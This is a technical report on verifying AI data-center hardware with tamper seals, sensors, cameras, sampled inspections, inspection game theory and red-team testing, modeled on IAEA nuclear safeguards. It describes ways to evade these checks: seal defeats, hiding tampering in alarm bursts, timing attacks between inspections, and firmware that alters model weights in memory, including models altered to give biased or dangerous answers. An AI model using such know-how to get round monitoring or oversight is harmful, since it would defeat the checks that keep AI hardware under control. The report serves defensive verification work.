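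Management controllers have a poor security record. Nvidia warns that they often run outside ordinary security monitoring, and that a compromised one can give an attacker lasting access to every system it controls. In August 2026, TechSpot reported on controller flaws that affected thousands of server motherboards. A month later, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a firmware that many of these controllers run. The operator may not need a flaw to tamper with a controller, because it has the administrator's password and usually decides which firmware to install. The verifier should therefore trust the controller's reports no more than it would trust the operator's own.

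Like a shared root key, a shared component in the alarm route limits how much better sensors can help. Suppose two sensors together detect 99% of attacks, but the operator has a 5% chance of controlling the logging server and being able to delete both alarms. The detection rate then falls to about 94%. Adding a third sensor would raise it by less than one percentage point, while adding a second, independent logging server that is equally hard to corrupt would raise it to almost 99%.

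### Changes made after the checks

In October 2026, Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware and hardware protection, worked with Nvidia to demonstrate how a compromised shared component can affect an AI system. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that an attacker who compromises the infrastructure under a model could affect the model's reasoning while remaining undetected by traditional security controls.

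*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how researchers altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In a second case, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack could take less than a minute, and users would not notice it. Two outside specialists in hardware security endorsed the findings.

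According to the full report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a component with enough privileges can change a model in memory after start-up, once the normal verification steps are over. The start-up attestation would then have been correct when it was made but out of date. Everything on the machine relies on the parts that control a running model. The report's list of these parts, quoted by Geller in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors.

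The researchers attacked models, not tamper sensors, so their work isn't evidence that anyone has silenced a lid alarm. But monitoring software on the same host is exposed in the same way, because it also passes a check when it loads and then sits in memory that a more privileged component might change.

According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium says the problem is not specific to Nvidia's hardware. Both may be right, but the protections help only when they are switched on, and in a data center the operator usually controls them. A verifier would need either proof that they are active or sensors with their own processor and memory.

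### Two devices without a common weakness

Nuclear inspectors pair sensors under a rule called dual containment and surveillance. Containment means seals and the enclosures they close, and surveillance mostly means cameras. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors often cover a credible diversion route with two devices that are "functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". They do this for added confidence when nuclear material is difficult to access. Two identical cameras would not qualify, even if they were far apart. The IAEA's examples of suitable pairs are two different types of seal, a seal plus surveillance, and two types of surveillance equipment based on different techniques.

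A cask of spent fuel might have a seal on its lid and a camera on the wall. The seal can show that someone opened the lid but not who did it or what they took, and footage of a crane lifting the cask doesn't show whether the fuel is still inside. If the lights fail, the camera can't record usable images, but the seal still works. To remove fuel without leaving evidence, an attacker has to forge or restore the seal and also fool the camera, and practice at one helps little with the other.

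Independent sensors can still share a point of failure further along the signal path. One older IAEA system collected images from up to six cameras on a single server, which could also query electronic seals. A camera and a seal connected to that server relied on the same computer and the same backup power unit, which lasted about 48 hours. The IAEA had each camera authenticate its images and keep a local copy, so a server failure would delay access to the images but not destroy them.

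Richter reports in *Containment and Surveillance* that recording only when something happens can cut the number of images by a factor of up to 20, compared with recording at fixed intervals. But if an electronic seal triggers the camera, an attacker who blocks the seal's signal also stops the camera from recording. A camera that also takes pictures at fixed intervals avoids this, but it produces some extra footage.

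### A hall with repairs every day

Surveillance is easier in a fuel store because little happens there. The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas where few activities could be mistaken for the removal of material. The head of the agency's surveillance team explains in the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* that even infrequent pictures can catch suspicious activity in a store where moving anything requires a crane.

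A data hall is much busier. In the earlier illustration, an eight-chip server had a 34% chance of needing to be opened within a year. At that rate, 10,000 servers would need about nine openings a day, each of which would look like the start of an attack. With single-use seals, about nine would have to be replaced every day.

Electronic seals are a better fit. The type the IAEA uses sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fiber and keeps an encrypted record of when each opening occurred and how long it lasted. Operators may open and close these seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the record with the declared work. In a data hall, a technician could declare a repair, open the seal, work in front of a camera and close the seal. The verifier would check that the declaration, the seal's record and the footage agree, and would ask for an explanation if, for example, a fan replacement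 that should take ten minutes took two hours.

None of this shows what the technician did inside the server with their back to the camera. One remedy is to move repairs to a bench with cameras overhead. The aisles then become more like a nuclear fuel store, because nobody has a reason to open a server there. Cameras could also cover the exits, which see even less activity because fewer servers leave the building than need repairs. The IAEA already places cameras at every transit point that nuclear material can pass through.

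The interval between camera images also has to change. The IAEA sets it so that at least two images capture any movement, which shows the direction. If a technician can slide out a server and carry it out of view in two minutes (an illustrative figure), the camera has to take an image at least once a minute.

The requirement to use different techniques transfers well to AI servers. The IAEA uses cameras alongside radiation detectors so that inspectors can check the photographs to find out what caused a change in radiation levels. A server could combine a fiber loop on the lid, a radio sensor for objects inside the case and a meter on the power cable. Someone who can bypass the loop without breaking the light path would still have to get past the radio sensor. The sensors also have different causes of false alarms. Heat, for example, can disturb the radio sensor but shouldn't affect the loop.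 Combining different sensors is an advantage only if they don't all report through the same controller.

### One alarm or two?

With two sensors on each server, the verifier has to decide whether one alarm is enough. If each sensor detects 90% of attacks and they miss attacks independently, accepting either alarm catches 99% of attacks (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), while requiring both alarms catches only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

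The reason to require both is to reduce false alarms. If 10,000 servers each have one sensor that gives a false alarm every ten years, together they produce 1,000 false alarms a year, or about 2.7 a day. The table below uses these illustrative figures. Where the rule requires two alarms, they must come from the same server within an hour of each other.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Caught if the operator has silenced one sensor | False alarms from 10,000 servers |
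| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 90% | None | 2.7 a day |
| Either of two sensors | 99% | 90% | 5.5 a day |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | None | One in 44 years |
| Any two of three sensors | 97% | 81% | One in 15 years |

Requiring both sensors to trigger before an alarm counts almost eliminates false alarms, but an operator then has to defeat only one sensor, and will choose the easier one. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to trigger avoids this weakness and still produces very few false alarms. This requires 10,000 extra sensors, each of which needs power, a key and maintenance.

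The one-hour limit is a weakness too. An attacker who knows about it could set off one sensor, wait 90 minutes and then set off the other. Extending the limit to a day slows this attack and still causes only about one false alarm every two years with two sensors, so there is little reason to keep it short.

The verifier can use different rules for different responses. If checking the footage and requesting a fresh signed report takes half an hour, doing this whenever either alarm goes off would take less than three hours a day, which one person can handle. Sending an inspector 5.5 times a day would be impractical, so the verifier could do that only when both alarms go off or when the footage doesn't explain a single alarm.

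False-alarm rates from other fields can be misleading when applied to AI servers. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability for a statistical test of nuclear accounts. If a verifier tested each of 10,000 servers daily at that rate, it would average 100 false alarms a day. One false alarm in ten years corresponds to a daily probability of about 0.03%.

### When hundreds of alarms arrive together

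The table assumes that false alarms are independent, but many are not. A power cut can set off every sensor in a row of racks. A technician who replaces one server may shake its neighbors, unplug a shared cable and let warm air into the aisle.

Suppose two power cuts a year each trigger both sensors on 500 servers. The rule that requires both sensors to trigger then produces 1,000 false alarms a year instead of one in 44 years. The alarms also come in two bursts, when the verifier's staff are least able to look at each one.

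An operator can hide tampering in such a burst of alarms by opening one server during the outage. The verifier would then have to find that server's alarm among 500. If it has time to examine only 25 of the servers, chosen at random, it has a 5% chance of including the right one. The operator also runs the building's power, so it could cause an outage deliberately.

Sensors that record the cause of an alarm make it much harder to hide tampering behind a power outage. An electronic seal with its own battery can distinguish a power loss from an opening. If an outage set off alarms on 500 servers, for example, the verifier would see that 499 had lost power and that somebody had opened the other for 14 minutes. A power meter that the verifier controls would also show which racks lost power, so the operator couldn't blame the outage for alarms on other racks.

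During planned maintenance, it is safer to keep recording alarms than to switch them off, although switching them off is easiest. The recorded alarms are marked as expected only for named servers and for a limited time. If the operator declares repairs on 12 servers and sensors detect openings on 13, the verifier can ask about the undeclared one.

An operator who plans to tamper with servers could first set off harmless alarms on them for months, until the verifier makes the sensors less sensitive or stops checking them. The verifier should require the operator to fix the source of repeated alarms, and should not let the operator change the sensors' settings.

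### Status messages and silence

If a sensor reports only when something is wrong, a cut cable looks the same as normal operation. Sensors therefore need to send regular "all is well" messages, as the accelerators do. The idea is old in nuclear safeguards. Richter describes a US system from the decade after 1977 that checked the condition of seals and cameras around the world over ordinary telephone lines.

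The sensor itself has to write each status message, after taking a fresh measurement. If the management controller writes it, the message shows only that the controller is working. Each message should also include a counter that increases every time and a random number the verifier has just sent. Otherwise, the operator could record a week of good messages and replay them.

The right interval between status messages depends on how quickly an attack could be finished. One of the IAEA's enrichment monitors sends status and alarm messages twice a day, so up to 12 hours could pass before anyone noticed a missing one. In the earlier example of an operator extracting a key, 40 hours of work remained after the server was open and the response took 12 hours, so the verifier could wait 12 hours for a message and still respond in time. That wait would be too long for an attack that takes an hour.

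Shorter intervals between messages also create false alarms. If 10,000 servers each send a message every ten minutes, the fleet sends 1.44 million messages a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random, a verifier that reacts to every missing message gets 14,400 alarms a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row cuts this to about 1.4 a day, and waiting for four cuts it to about one every 70 days. Each additional missed message required gives an attacker ten more minutes before the alarm.

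Losses are rarely so random, since one broken switch can disconnect every sensor in a hall. The sensors then need to store their records until the link returns. One older IAEA camera could hold up to 150,000 images on a 2-gigabyte card, enough for 104 days at one image a minute or 17 days at one every ten seconds. A modern card would hold far more, but an operator could still erase evidence by cutting the link, altering a server and waiting for new images to overwrite the old ones. The verifier should therefore know how long each device can store its records, and treat any longer outage as a break in continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that the hardware has not changed since it was last verified.

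Numbered records help here too. If each record also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can remove a record from the middle without leaving a visible gap. The operator can still destroy the camera and any footage it hasn't sent, but would then have to explain the damage to the verifier.

### Should the network disable chips by itself?

An automatic response is fast, and it still works if the operator cuts the link to the verifier. But Richter describes seals and cameras as a complement to nuclear accounting that gives only indications of a possible diversion. A network that permanently disables chips would do so at every such indication, without proof.

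With one sensor per server, 1,000 false alarms a year would destroy 8,000 of the fleet's 80,000 chips if each alarm destroyed the chips in its server. If the network instead suspended each server until someone checked it, and the check took five days, about 14 servers (0.14% of the fleet) would be idle at any time, which an operator might well accept.

Bursts of suspensions are harder to tolerate. A single power cut could suspend 500 servers, and a fault or intrusion in the network's central software could suspend all 10,000. A system that can switch off a country's AI hardware is also a target for sabotage, and a state would have good reason to refuse to install it.

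The decision is easier if the network has no command for disabling chips. If permanent erasure stays within the boundary that raised the alarm, as suggested earlier, the wider network can issue only approvals that expire. A server that raises an alarm or stops reporting doesn't get its next approval, and it stops running when the current one expires. A two-day approval would keep the hall running through most link failures, but it would also let an operator use a server for up to two days after an intrusion that the server's own circuits missed.

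A daily limit on automatic suspensions would contain the damage from a faulty network, but if the limit is 20 servers, an operator could set off 20 harmless alarms and then open another server that day without having it suspended. To prevent this, servers above the limit could keep running while the verifier rejects their attestations until somebody has checked the servers. This would disrupt the operator little if the alarms are false, and would keep it from benefiting from forged reports if an alarm is real. The circuit that erases the keys to model weights should be exempt from the limit.

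## Scheduling inspections

Sensors measure only what their designers chose, so inspectors still have to visit the data hall to find drilled panels or counterfeit seals, and to confirm that the sensors on the servers are the ones the verifier installed. Because a team can examine a few hundred servers in a visit but not ten thousand, the verifier has to decide what to check, on how many servers, and when.

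### What an inspector can check

The IAEA makes quick checks on many items and slow checks on a few. Its inspectors count items to see whether any are missing, measure some with instruments accurate to a few percent, and send samples to laboratories, whose measurements are usually accurate to within 1%. In 2009 the IAEA checked about 28,000 seals but analyzed only 539 samples destructively. The same approach makes sense for AI hardware, where the checks differ even more in cost.

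| Layer | Check | Time and cost | Intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility | Metal seals on doors and cabinets | About $1 per seal, plus laboratory work after removal | Brief access; a new seal each time |
| Facility | Camera records | Hours of review per camera, which staff can do remotely | The verifier sees who works where |
| Server | Fiber-optic or electronic seal on the lid | About $100 to a few thousand dollars per seal; quick to read on the spot | Access to the racks |
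| Server | Surface of the enclosure | Cheap by eye; instruments may need a skilled inspector | The server may have to leave the rack |
| Package | Layer-by-layer imaging of the chip | Slow and expensive | Destroys the chip; its maker may have to disclose the design |

Seals that are cheap to buy can take more work to check than expensive ones. According to NEI Magazine, the IAEA's standard metal seal costs about a dollar, but inspectors have to cut it off and take it to Vienna, where staff compare marks inside the cap with an earlier photograph. About two people handle some 18,000 seals a year, or roughly 12 minutes a seal. Electronic seals cost far more, but an inspector can read them on site. At an illustrative price of $3,000 each, electronic seals for 10,000 eight-chip servers would cost $30 million. That is a little over 1% of the price of the chips inside, assuming $30,000 a chip.

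Camera footage takes time to review. A camera that takes one image a minute produces about 131,000 in three months, and a reviewer who looks at ten a second (an illustrative speed) would need 3.6 hours for each camera. The IAEA's review software can pick out the images in which something changed, but this helps less in a busy aisle than in a quiet storage area.

An inspector has to check an enclosure's whole surface. The IAEA uses a laser scanner on containers that maps dents, pits and cracks and compares them with an earlier scan, which would reveal a panel that someone had cut and rewelded. Smartt and Gastelum warn that an operator may forbid instruments that actively probe an enclosure, in which case the inspector would have to check it by eye with a flashlight and a photograph.

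The most thorough check destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory would strip a chip one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the declared design. The laboratory would also have to check that the design itself contains no backdoor. Modern chips have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometers across, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. At $30,000 a chip, scanning a 100-layer design once this way would destroy $3 million of hardware.

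This shortcut works well for a backdoor that the factory put into every chip, because any copy will contain it. It works poorly for finding a chip that the operator edited individually, since inspectors see only one layer of each copy and the edit may be in another. Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only certain components, such as the security module. This is much faster and covers the root of trust, but it misses changes elsewhere on the chip.

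### How many servers to examine

Suppose that the operator has altered *d* of *N* servers and an inspector examines *n* of them, chosen at random. Any one altered server escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the verifier will accept a probability β of missing them all, then

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

For 10,000 servers, 100 of them altered, and β = 0.05, the formula gives an n of about 295, and the exact answer is 294. The formula is an approximation because it assumes that altered servers escape inspection independently, when in fact each one that escapes makes the others slightly less likely to. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* explains that the IAEA's own sample-size formula also approximates an exact one.

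If an inspector examines n of N servers but notices only half of the altered ones examined, each altered server escapes detection with probability 1 − n/(2N), and the required sample doubles to about 590 servers.

| Servers altered out of 10,000 | Sample if the inspector notices every altered server | Sample if the inspector notices half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 | 295 | 590 |
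| 10 | 2,589 | 5,177 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible in one round |

To reliably find a single altered server, inspectors have to examine almost all of them. If they notice only half of the altered servers they examine, a complete round has a 50% chance of finding a single one, and they would need five complete rounds to pass 95%, assuming each round gives an independent chance of detection. Sampling is therefore nearly useless against the theft of model weights, which requires only one altered server.

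Sampling works much better against violations that need many chips. The IAEA bases its sample sizes on how many items would have to be altered to yield what it calls a "significant quantity" of material. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold. If a serious violation takes 10,000 chips, the operator has to alter 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a sample of 24 has a 95% chance of including one. The size of the fleet hardly matters if the altered share stays the same. With 1% of servers altered, a fleet of 100,000 requires a sample of 299, only four more than a fleet of 10,000.

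If we assume that each server takes 15 minutes to examine, a sample of 295 takes 74 hours, or about a week for two inspectors. The inspectors should draw the sample after they arrive, from servers the operator has already declared, because an operator that learns the selection a day early can replace any altered servers in it with clean ones.

### How easily attackers have defeated seals

The assumption that inspectors notice half of the altered servers may be too optimistic. From about 1991, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, tested seals by trying to open and reclose them without being caught. The team reported defeating all 79 designs it examined (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995, *Vulnerability Assessment of Passive Tamper-Indicating Seals*), and a year later reported defeating 94 out of 94, including three electronic seals (Johnston and Garcia, 1996,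 *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). The slowest of the 132 attacks in the 1996 paper took about two hours, and the most expensive cost $750. Much of this work is now 20 to 30 years old.

By 2006 the team had demonstrated 393 attacks on 244 seal designs, including some in nuclear use. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarizes the fastest attack on each design, carried out by one well-practiced person using tools that almost anyone can buy.

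| Fastest attack on each of 244 seals | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to carry it out | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The attackers often needed much longer to become proficient, but an operator with thousands of sealed servers would have time to practice. Spending more on a seal barely slowed the attack, adding an average of 0.3 seconds per extra dollar.

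These numbers depend partly on judgment. Rigorous blind tests with real users or inspectors confirmed only 7% of the attacks, and informal tests another 7%. For 52%, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own experience. The evidence is strong that seals were generally easy to defeat, but much weaker on how often an attack would fool a particular inspector.

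In these studies, a seal counted as defeated if the attack fooled the inspection procedure in use at the time, so a better procedure could catch some of these attacks. According to Johnston, 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. Johnston recommended that inspectors learn the most likely attacks on their own seals and practice on samples that have already been attacked.

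Better inspection would not necessarily stop 60% of attackers, because some seals had several known weaknesses, and an attacker who hears that inspectors now look for one can use another. Security managers also have to apply the countermeasures. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, 2002) describes managers who relaxed on hearing that a simple fix existed and then never applied it.

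The same paper grades defeats by how closely an inspector has to look to detect them: a routine check, a careful look at the outside, opening the seal, or forensic analysis. For about 15% of 289 defeats, the team knew of no method that would reveal the attack. Forensic analysis of every seal would be slow, so a verifier could make routine checks on the whole sample, then open the suspicious seals and a few others chosen at random. If inspectors wrongly suspect even 1% of intact seals, a visit to 295 servers would produce about three false accusations, roughly the number of altered servers the sample would contain if the operator had altered 100.

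Newer seals address some of these weaknesses. The IAEA's electronic seal sends a light pulse through its fiber about eight times a second, and in 2011 the agency said it knew of no way to splice the fiber between pulses. The agency has since adopted a passive seal with a unique etched pattern, which inspectors photograph in the field and compare with three reference photographs. Sandia has made a prototype seal that turns visibly brown within a day where air gets in. NEI Magazine explains how these last two seals work but gives no attack times for either, so it is unclear how they would have done at Los Alamos.

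An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector comes, which gives the attacker time to erase it. Johnston's own solution was an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds secret information and destroys it when someone tampers. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to recreate the lost information. The enclosure-derived keys discussed earlier use the same idea.

### One visit a quarter or one layer a month

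A verifier that can check each layer four times a year could check all three in one visit each quarter, or check a different layer each month. The number of checks is the same, but the monthly schedule gives the operator less time between visits. The shorter gap only helps if the layer being inspected would show signs of the attack.

| Layers where the attack leaves a trace | All three layers every quarter: longest and average wait | One layer each month: longest and average wait |
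| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 3 months; 1.5 months | 1 month; 0.5 months |
| Two | 3 months; 1.5 months | 2 months; 0.8 months |
| Only one | 3 months; 1.5 months | 3 months; 1.5 months |

The table assumes that an attack could happen at any time and that checking the right layer always reveals it. Opening a server in the hall might leave traces on the camera record and the lid, so it belongs in the second row. A chip altered before it left the factory belongs in the last row, and checking monthly does not reveal the alteration any sooner.

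Staggered visits have other drawbacks. They take three trips instead of one, and an inspector who finds a scratched lid during the server visit may have to wait for the footage that would explain it. Evidence also has to last until an inspector checks it. The older IAEA camera described earlier could store just enough images for a quarterly check at one a minute, but at one every ten seconds it would run out of space long before the check.

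As a compromise, inspectors can look at every layer on each monthly visit but rotate which layer gets the full sample. They then have some chance of finding any visible sign of tampering within a month, and can follow it from one layer to the next during the same visit.

### Random visits

An operator that knows the dates of inspections can tamper with servers between them. Suppose that altering a group of servers and restoring their seals takes 20 days, and that anyone who visits during that time would notice. If visits fall on the first of every month, the operator can start on the second and always finish before the next visit. If the verifier instead decides at random each day whether to visit, with a 12 in 365 chance of doing so, it makes the same number of visits on average but has a 49% chance of arriving during those 20 days.

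Purely random visits sometimes leave long gaps. In this example, a given 90-day period has a 5% chance of passing without a visit. Combining fixed and random visits is therefore better. *Distributing inspections in space and time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2013) studies a problem of this kind, in which inspectors visit several facilities at the start and end of a set period and add interim visits to shorten the time to detection.

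Inspectors must get in quickly for a visit to be a surprise. Sandia's overview *Containment and Surveillance* describes inspections by ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, in which up to two hours could pass between the notice and the inspectors' arrival at the place they wanted to see. Cameras took frequent pictures during the delay. In a data hall, two hours is plenty of time to swap several servers, so cameras would have to cover the aisles and exits from the moment of notice.

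### Inspection games

How often does the verifier have to visit? Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, when the question was arms control. Suppose that an undetected violation is worth 1 to the operator and getting caught costs it 9 (illustrative values). If the verifier inspects with probability p and an inspection always catches a violation, the operator's expected gain from cheating is

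(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

If inspections catch every violation, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of inspection, p, is above 0.1. If they catch only half, p has to be above 0.2. Heavier penalties lower the required probability, but deterring a state that expects no serious consequences takes many more inspections.

Announcing the probability of an inspection, but not its date, helps the verifier. Without a commitment, a verifier that expects compliance would be tempted to skip inspections, and an operator that foresees this would be tempted to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys these problems and shows why they are suited to leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. An operator that believes the announced probability is above the threshold has no reason to cheat.

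Scheduling is harder when the verifier has a limited number of visits and the operator can count them. Suppose the verifier has one visit to use over two months, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from cheating successfully. If the verifier always visits in the same month, the operator can cheat safely in the other. The verifier does best by visiting in the first month with probability 1/3. Cheating in the first month then gains the operator 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting, and cheating in the second month only if the visit has already happened, also gains 1/3 on average, because the chance of an early visit is 1/3.

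*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the general case. With three visits over 12 months and the same payoffs, the verifier should visit in the first month with probability 0.22, and the operator's expected gain is 0.55. If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from success, the probability of a visit in the first month falls to 0.09 and the operator's expected gain falls to 0.07. A heavy penalty makes unused visits a strong deterrent, so the verifier can save more of them for later.

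Under von Stengel's assumptions, the best probabilities don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which the verifier wouldn't know. If the inspector commits to the random schedule, the operator acts legally as long as visits remain. An annual quota is therefore risky, because once the operator has counted the last visit, it is free to cheat until the new year. A daily lottery without a quota avoids this problem, as does adding new visits before the old ones run out.

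The model also assumes that an inspector always catches a violation from the same period and never catches an earlier one. With tamper-evident hardware, an inspector in May can still find a seal broken in March, but can also miss tampering, as the Los Alamos results show. Avenhaus found that the best strategies for inspections over time depend sensitively on such assumptions, so the exact probabilities are less reliable than the advice to stay unpredictable and keep some visits in reserve.

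### One team, one checklist

The sample of 590 servers assumes that inspectors miss altered servers at random. If the operator has learned to repair a lid so well that nothing on the checklist reveals the repair, inspectors could examine all 10,000 servers and find nothing, and a second team using the same checklist would also find nothing. A different method might detect the repair. If an eddy-current reading reveals every such repair, 295 readings are enough. Varying the methods therefore takes priority over adding inspectors, although it requires more equipment and training.

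A second team protects against a careless or bribed first one. If two teams examine the same servers and each independently notices half of the altered ones, together they notice three quarters. The required sample then falls from 590 servers to 393, but the two teams carry out 787 examinations in total, a third more than one team would need. Having the second team recheck only a tenth of the servers takes less work but achieves little, because a recheck of 30 servers has a 26% chance of including even one altered server when 1% of the fleet is altered. Teams may also relax, as guards can, if they know that others will check their work.

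Reference photographs are another shared weakness. Anyone who can change the stored pictures can make a counterfeit seal match, and every team that uses them will approve it. Keeping a signed second copy with another party costs very little, since three photographs per seal, at an illustrative 5 megabytes each, take up only 150 gigabytes for 10,000 seals. But a second copy doesn't help if the server already had an implant when it was first photographed, so someone other than the installer should examine the server and take the first photographs.

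Access is harder to fix because the operator controls it. Inspectors who always come through the same door and wait for the same escort give the operator predictable warning, and they may see only the aisles the escort chooses. The agreement could let them pick a row when they arrive and have any server in it pulled out. The operator would then have to keep confidential material out of sight everywhere, and might have to interrupt a training run if inspectors take one of its servers offline.

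### Repairs as planned openings

A repair gives the operator a legitimate reason to break a seal. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 eight-chip servers needed about 3,400 openings a year, or nine a day. If each opening took two hours, attending them all would take 18 hours of inspector time a day.

The verifier should decide at random whether to inspect a repaired server, and only after the technician has closed it. If inspectors instead attended a random selection of repairs, the operator could see whether one was in the room and tamper only when none was. If the verifier examines one repaired server in ten, about one a day, and detects half of the alterations in those it examines, an operator that altered 100 servers during repairs would have a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once, but one that altered a single server would have only a 5% chance.

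The operator's technicians would normally do the repair themselves. They may also have to fit the seals, since Johnston and Maerli note that fear of espionage can keep foreign inspectors from handling a state's nuclear items. The verifier can still control the steps around the repair:

1. The operator declares the server, the fault, the technician and the parts it expects to replace.
2. Before anyone breaks the seal, the verifier reads it and records the condition of the enclosure, in person or through its own equipment.
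3. The technician works at a bench under the verifier's cameras. The record lists when the server was open, who touched it, and the identity of every part that went in or came out.
4. The verifier takes the old seal and holds the removed parts until it has checked them.
5. Someone other than the technician checks that the new seal came from the verifier's stock, tests that it is closed, and takes new reference photographs of the seal and enclosure.
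6. The server produces a fresh attestation. The verifier compares it with the repair record, draws lots for a physical examination, and only then accepts the server's signatures again.

Reading the old seal before a repair keeps an operator that tampered with the server from using the repair to get rid of the evidence. Otherwise, the new seal would protect the alteration. This check is easy to skip when a server is down and the operator is losing money. The IAEA has a similar rule for its electronic seals. An operator's staff may attach one, but inspectors have to verify it before anyone detaches it.

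The supply of new seals needs the same care. According to Johnston and Garcia, how well a seal works depends partly on how it is bought, stored, issued and disposed of, because an operator with spare genuine seals doesn't need to counterfeit any. The verifier should account for every seal it issues, including the ones that technicians spoil.

Good design can prevent some openings. The IAEA's newer cameras keep the sensitive electronics in a sealed core, so outside technicians can replace other parts without breaking the seal. A server could likewise keep its fans and power supplies in an outer compartment. Replacing a faulty accelerator would still require opening the core. If each server has a 34% chance of needing this each year, about 71% of them will have been opened at least once within three years. The verifier's confidence in those servers will then depend more on the repair records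 than on the inspection at installation.

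## Testing the layers separately and together

An inspector can confirm that a seal or sensor is still in place, but finding out whether it would stop a capable operator requires a skilled team to try to get past it. Most formal testing of this kind covers one device at a time, and very little of it involves AI hardware.

### What a FIPS 140-3 level covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, cards or software that hold keys and encrypt data. Federal agencies have to use it for modules that they or their contractors operate. The standard has four security levels, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as increasing and qualitative. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarizes what each level requires of the hardware.

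| Level | Physical protection |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Visible traces of tampering, and a casing that hides the internals |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings; sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets; seals that an inspector can tell apart; protection or testing against abnormal operating conditions |
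| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

Laboratories have to physically handle a module to test some tamper defenses. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* gives the example of checking whether a tamper sticker comes off without leaving evidence.

A high level is good evidence about the module, but only inside the module's boundary. AMD offers tamper monitoring for its chips and leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the chip into a product. That company also has to connect the monitoring to the rest of the system. If it does this incorrectly, a well-tested chip could detect an attack without the server ever passing on the alarm. The label can also cover less than a buyer expects. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* mentions encryption libraries at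 level 1, and a software library has no tamper protection of its own.

The program does track some dependence between modules. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), a module can lose its active status if it contains another module whose validation has lapsed. This keeps the paperwork consistent but doesn't test whether breaking the outer module makes the inner one easier to break. The program added guidance on reusing evidence from physical tests in September 2025, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. Reuse saves money, but two certificates based on the same evidence represent only one test, so anything the laboratory overlooked affects both.

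A level also gives no estimate of the money or time an attacker would need. The agencies that buy these modules want to protect their own secrets, so the owner is on the defender's side, but a state that owns AI hardware can practice attacks on thousands of units for years. The certificate lists the version and configuration that the laboratory tested, and attackers may find flaws later. When someone reports a flaw, NIST and its Canadian counterpart investigate and can revoke the validation, add a warning or do nothing.

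A talk at ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, argued that tamper-evidence tests under the previous version of the standard were becoming less valuable, because much of the exposed circuitry had moved inside chips and many machines had moved into guarded buildings. For AI verification, guarded buildings are a reason to value the tests more, since the guards work for the operator being verified.

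### How much whole-system evidence is public

No published test appears to have had one team attack the data hall, the server and the chip package of an AI system. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they propose do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical ones until these are much further developed. They call for red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, either by companies and intelligence agencies or through a NIST contest. A suitable tamper-proof server enclosure still has to be designed and manufactured, so a red team could not yet test that part of the defenses.

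Public tests cover only parts of the problem. Researchers have tried radio sensors in ordinary servers and computers, and the 2025 memory-bus attacks showed how a weak server processor can undermine trust in an accelerator. CENSUS, a security firm, evaluated Intel processors and Nvidia H100s on Google Cloud, checking their attestations, key hierarchies and runtime integrity. TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design of Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data in sealed cloud environments. Such reviews can find serious mistakes, but they don't measure how long an enclosure would resist drilling.

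### Attacking one layer, then all of them

A test program could begin by testing each layer alone. One team tries to remove a dummy server from the hall, another tries to open a sealed server without raising an alarm, and a third tries to extract a key from a packaged chip. These tests are fairly cheap, so designers can repeat them after every change.

The next tests assume that an attacker has already defeated the outer layers. The organizers give the team whatever that attack would have produced, such as the server in the team's own laboratory, the keys stored outside the package, and months without interruption. Without this stage, the tests could miss a weak inner layer because few teams would get past a strong outer one. In the final stage, a team starts outside the building without this help and tries to carry out the whole attack.

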